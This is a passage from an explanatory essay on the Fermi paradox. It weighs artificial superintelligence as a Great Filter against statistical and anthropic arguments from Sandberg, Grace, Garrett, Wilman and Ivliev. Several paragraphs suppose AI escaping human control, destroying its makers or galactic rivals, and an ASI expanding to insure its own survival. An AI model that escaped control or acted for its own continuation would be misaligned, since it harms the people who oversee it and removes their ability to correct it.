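A selection effect also matters, because humans could only have evolved where no expanding machine had already taken over. Hanson and three co-authors used this idea in their 2021 "grabby aliens" model, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) discusses. The effect makes an empty sky weaker evidence that machines are harmless, but Garrett's version still has a problem. If ten million civilizations had arisen in the galaxy every billion years and even a few of their machines had spread, the galaxy would have filled up long ago. Finding it unfilled would suggest that civilizations are rare.

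### A filter with almost no exceptions

Even if no ASI ever spreads, the filter can explain the Fermi paradox only if it stops nearly every civilization. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord make this point about all theories of self-destruction in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They write that if only 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox.

The earlier illustration, with 0.02 new civilizations a year and four in the galaxy at once, shows why. Suppose that 1 percent of civilizations last a million years instead of 200:

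L = (0.99 × 200) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 10,200 years

N = 0.02 × 10,200 ≈ 204

About 200 of the 204 civilizations belong to the long-lived minority. By Prantzos's formula for spacing, neighbors would be roughly 5,600 light-years apart instead of 40,000, so a civilization that lasted a million years would have time for dozens of exchanges with its neighbor. The average number of long-lived civilizations would stay below one only if fewer than one in 20,000 civilizations passed the filter.

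The limit is much tighter if survivors settle other stars, because one of them could fill the galaxy. At a rate of 0.02 a year, 100 million civilizations would arise over five billion years. If each had one chance in 100 million of surviving and expanding, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one had done so.

Garrett can answer that AI is a better candidate than most for a failure this widespread, because he expects every technical civilization to build it, whereas wars and plagues depend on local accidents. But the same danger doesn't guarantee the same result. Alien species would differ in their biology, their politics and the machines they built, and any of these differences could let some of them survive.

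A more promising reply is that AI need not be the only filter. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, point out that there may be several filters of comparable difficulty. Suppose an early filter lets only one civilization arise every 100 million years, or 50 in five billion years. If AI then stopped 99 out of 100, the expected number of survivors would be 0.5, with a 61 percent chance that the galaxy had none. AI could be as deadly as Garrett fears, but the early filter would account for most of the silence.

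### What the silence is evidence for

Garrett assigns a single number to each group of factors in the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this practice creates the paradox because it treats guesses as certain. To demonstrate the problem, they multiply nine factors to get the chance of a civilization arising around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2.

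Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine factors gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilization per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. A few low values are enough to make the product tiny, and the midpoint calculation leaves them out.

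Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real Drake equation. They let L run from 100 years to ten billion, with each tenfold step equally likely. They gave by far the widest range to fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry produces life, and they put the uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Before taking the silence into account, they calculated an average N of 27 million but a median of only 0.32, with a 52 percent chance that N is less than one and a 38 percent chance that humans are alone in the observable universe.

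To account for the lack of detected civilizations, they used Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence. This made combinations of values that predict a crowded galaxy less probable and the rest more probable. They tested four versions of the evidence, from finding nothing around 1,000 stars to the absence of any settlers in this part of the galaxy. The median of fl fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, and that of L by at most a factor of about two.

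The difference depends on how low each factor can go. Even if every civilization lasted only 100 years, N could be as high as 10,000 if every other factor took the most favorable value in its range. So a low enough fl can guarantee a silent galaxy, but a short L can't. And if life almost never begins, we can learn very little from the silence about how long civilizations last. Before the silence is taken into account, the assumed range for L gives lifetimes of 100 to 200 years a probability of only about 4 percent, and the silence barely raises it.

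Sandberg and colleagues say that this result could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if fc, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, turned out to be extremely uncertain. Finding life that began independently on Mars, the discovery Bostrom dreaded, would be a large step toward narrowing the uncertainty about the past steps. Garrett in effect removes that uncertainty by setting the combined biological factors at 0.1, which leaves only L to explain the silence.

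### Grace's case for a late filter

Katja Grace reached a more pessimistic conclusion by starting from different evidence, the fact that humans exist. In the honours thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applied three rival principles for reasoning about one's own place in the world. One of them, the self-indication assumption, holds that a possible world is more probable the more people it contains who you could be.

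In *Very Bad News*, Hanson explains how this bears on the filter. Imagine three equally likely worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world and before intelligence in the second, so only one planet in each reaches humanity's stage. In the third world the filter comes after intelligence, so all three planets reach that stage. Humans could be on any of the five planets with intelligent life, and three of those are in the third world. The probability of a late filter therefore rises from one third to three fifths. Hanson, who accepts the assumption, wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival.

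Grace holds that at most one of the three principles is correct, but finds that each can imply that human extinction is more likely than people otherwise think. The results of one, the self-sampling assumption, depend on which people one counts. The self-indication assumption, if right, weighs heavily against the very strong early filters that Sandberg and colleagues consider plausible.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* presents simulations as another problem for this reasoning. A civilization with powerful enough computers could simulate vast numbers of people like us, so an assumption that favors worlds with many such people also favors worlds full of simulations. Anyone who accepts that assumption should suspect that they are in a simulation, and the empty sky they see might then be no evidence about the universe outside.

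Grace's argument also gives no special support to AI as the filter. A reader commenting on *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's blog post about the thesis, concluded that the argument makes AI less of a concern relative to other dangers. The argument raises the probability only of disasters that could be part of the filter, and according to Hanson's objection, an ASI that spreads is not one of them.

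### Garrett's second explanation

Garrett's 2025 explanation, that civilizations soon move beyond detectable technology, replaces L with a detection window, τd. This is the period in which a civilization's technology is neither too weak nor too advanced for human instruments to notice:

τd = (1/α) × ln(Kmax / Kmin)

Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology that astronomers could detect, and α is the yearly rate at which technology grows. Garrett assumes that a technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. The detection window in years is therefore the natural logarithm of a million, about 14, divided by α. If technology doubles every five years, α is about 0.14 and the window lasts about 100 years. If it doubles every 25 years, the window lasts about 500 years. A civilization run by an ASI with an α of 1 or more would be detectable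 for less than 20 years.

The length of the window depends far more on the growth rate than on the total improvement. If the improvement were a factor of 10¹⁵ instead of a million, the 100-year window would grow only to about 250 years. With the same birth rate as in his 2024 paper, a 100-year window gives one detectable civilization, just as a 100-year lifetime did. Extinction is no longer needed to explain why so few civilizations are detectable, and he writes that a civilization "might endure for eons" after it disappears from view. This explanation is closer to the ninth reason on Pomeroy's list, undetectable communication, than to the fourth, self-destruction.

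Earth's history gives the idea some support. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, notes that a few powerful analog transmitters dominated the planet's radio signature from about 1930 to 1990. Many weak digital devices have dominated it since then, but most searches still look for the older kind of signal. These searches are also more likely to find civilizations that advance slowly, because those stay detectable for longer.

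But the window closes only for technologies that a civilization abandons. Garrett acknowledges that automatic beacons could run for thousands of years after their builders moved on, and that an advanced AI might build stronger beacons instead of abandoning them. Structures that collect a star's energy could emit waste heat for millions of years. He recommends looking for that heat, but if such structures were common, most advanced civilizations would not have a short window.

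The new model also reopens Fermi's question of why nobody has arrived. Its civilizations endure for eons, which gives them plenty of time to reach other stars, whereas those in the old model died within 200 years. Garrett still has his earlier worry about AI. In the 2025 paper, he cites the 2024 one among warnings that AI may escape control, and he asks near the end whether human intelligence will still be around to see what SETI finds.

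### Other late filters

Wilman and colleagues agree with Garrett that ASI could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but they call the implications for SETI and the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut". Other dangers that civilizations create for themselves could produce the same short lifetime. If energy use kept growing at its current rate of 2.6 percent a year, for example, waste heat alone would begin to warm the planet directly by about 2250. That is 290 years after Garrett's starting date of 1960, so even without ASI, a civilization that couldn't stop growing might last only a little longer than his upper figure. They add that energy use could level off instead. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes depopulation as another late filter.

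Wilman and colleagues also consider what finding an alien ASI would mean. If building one takes only a small advance on present technology, the discovery would be reassuring, because it would show that civilizations can get well past humanity's stage. If it takes a major leap, that leap could be the filter. In that case, machines with no trace of living makers would be evidence for a late filter of Garrett's kind. Astronomers might not be able to tell which case applied.

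They also discuss a stealthy version of the machines Bailey imagined, which destroy rivals across the galaxy. Stealth answers the objection that such machines should be visible, but it also makes the idea very hard to test, because the idea predicts an empty sky.

### Ivliev's quiet expansion

In a June 2026 preprint, Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, places the filter one step later than Garrett does, before "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the stage at which AI-run industry can maintain and extend itself beyond its home planet. He thinks old, stable civilizations probably never developed such industry in any part of the galaxy from which they could have reached the solar system. If they had, some would have sent out probes.

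Ivliev's case rests on how little energy the probes would need. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what a large nuclear power station generates in half a day. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within 100 light-years. He argues that even a civilization with no interest in conquest would want backups of its knowledge and living species in case of disaster at home.

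Ivliev uses this argument to answer the astronomer Sergei Popov, who argued in May 2026 that rational AI would see no point in expanding across the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that AI would see no point in building empires, but he thinks backups would still be worthwhile and doubts that every civilization would refuse to make them. The same reasoning is also a problem for Garrett, because an ASI that had outlived its makers would gain as much as they would from having a second home to insure its survival.

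Garrett's premise that AI outpaces space settlement still holds in late 2026. AI has kept improving quickly, while humans have no self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth and, as Ivliev notes, no system there that can repair or copy itself without supplies from Earth. SpaceX's planned orbital data centers may speed up the growth of space industry, but they would not give humans a refuge.

Ivliev expects any successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes that use little power and seldom send signals. Surveys for the waste heat of galaxy-wide civilizations would miss them. According to Sandberg and colleagues, one such survey of 100,000 galaxies found no civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight. To find quiet probes, Ivliev wants searches of the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system. He treats the lack of artifacts so far as evidence that nobody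 has passed the threshold nearby, but that evidence is still thin because, as he says, such searches remain underdeveloped.
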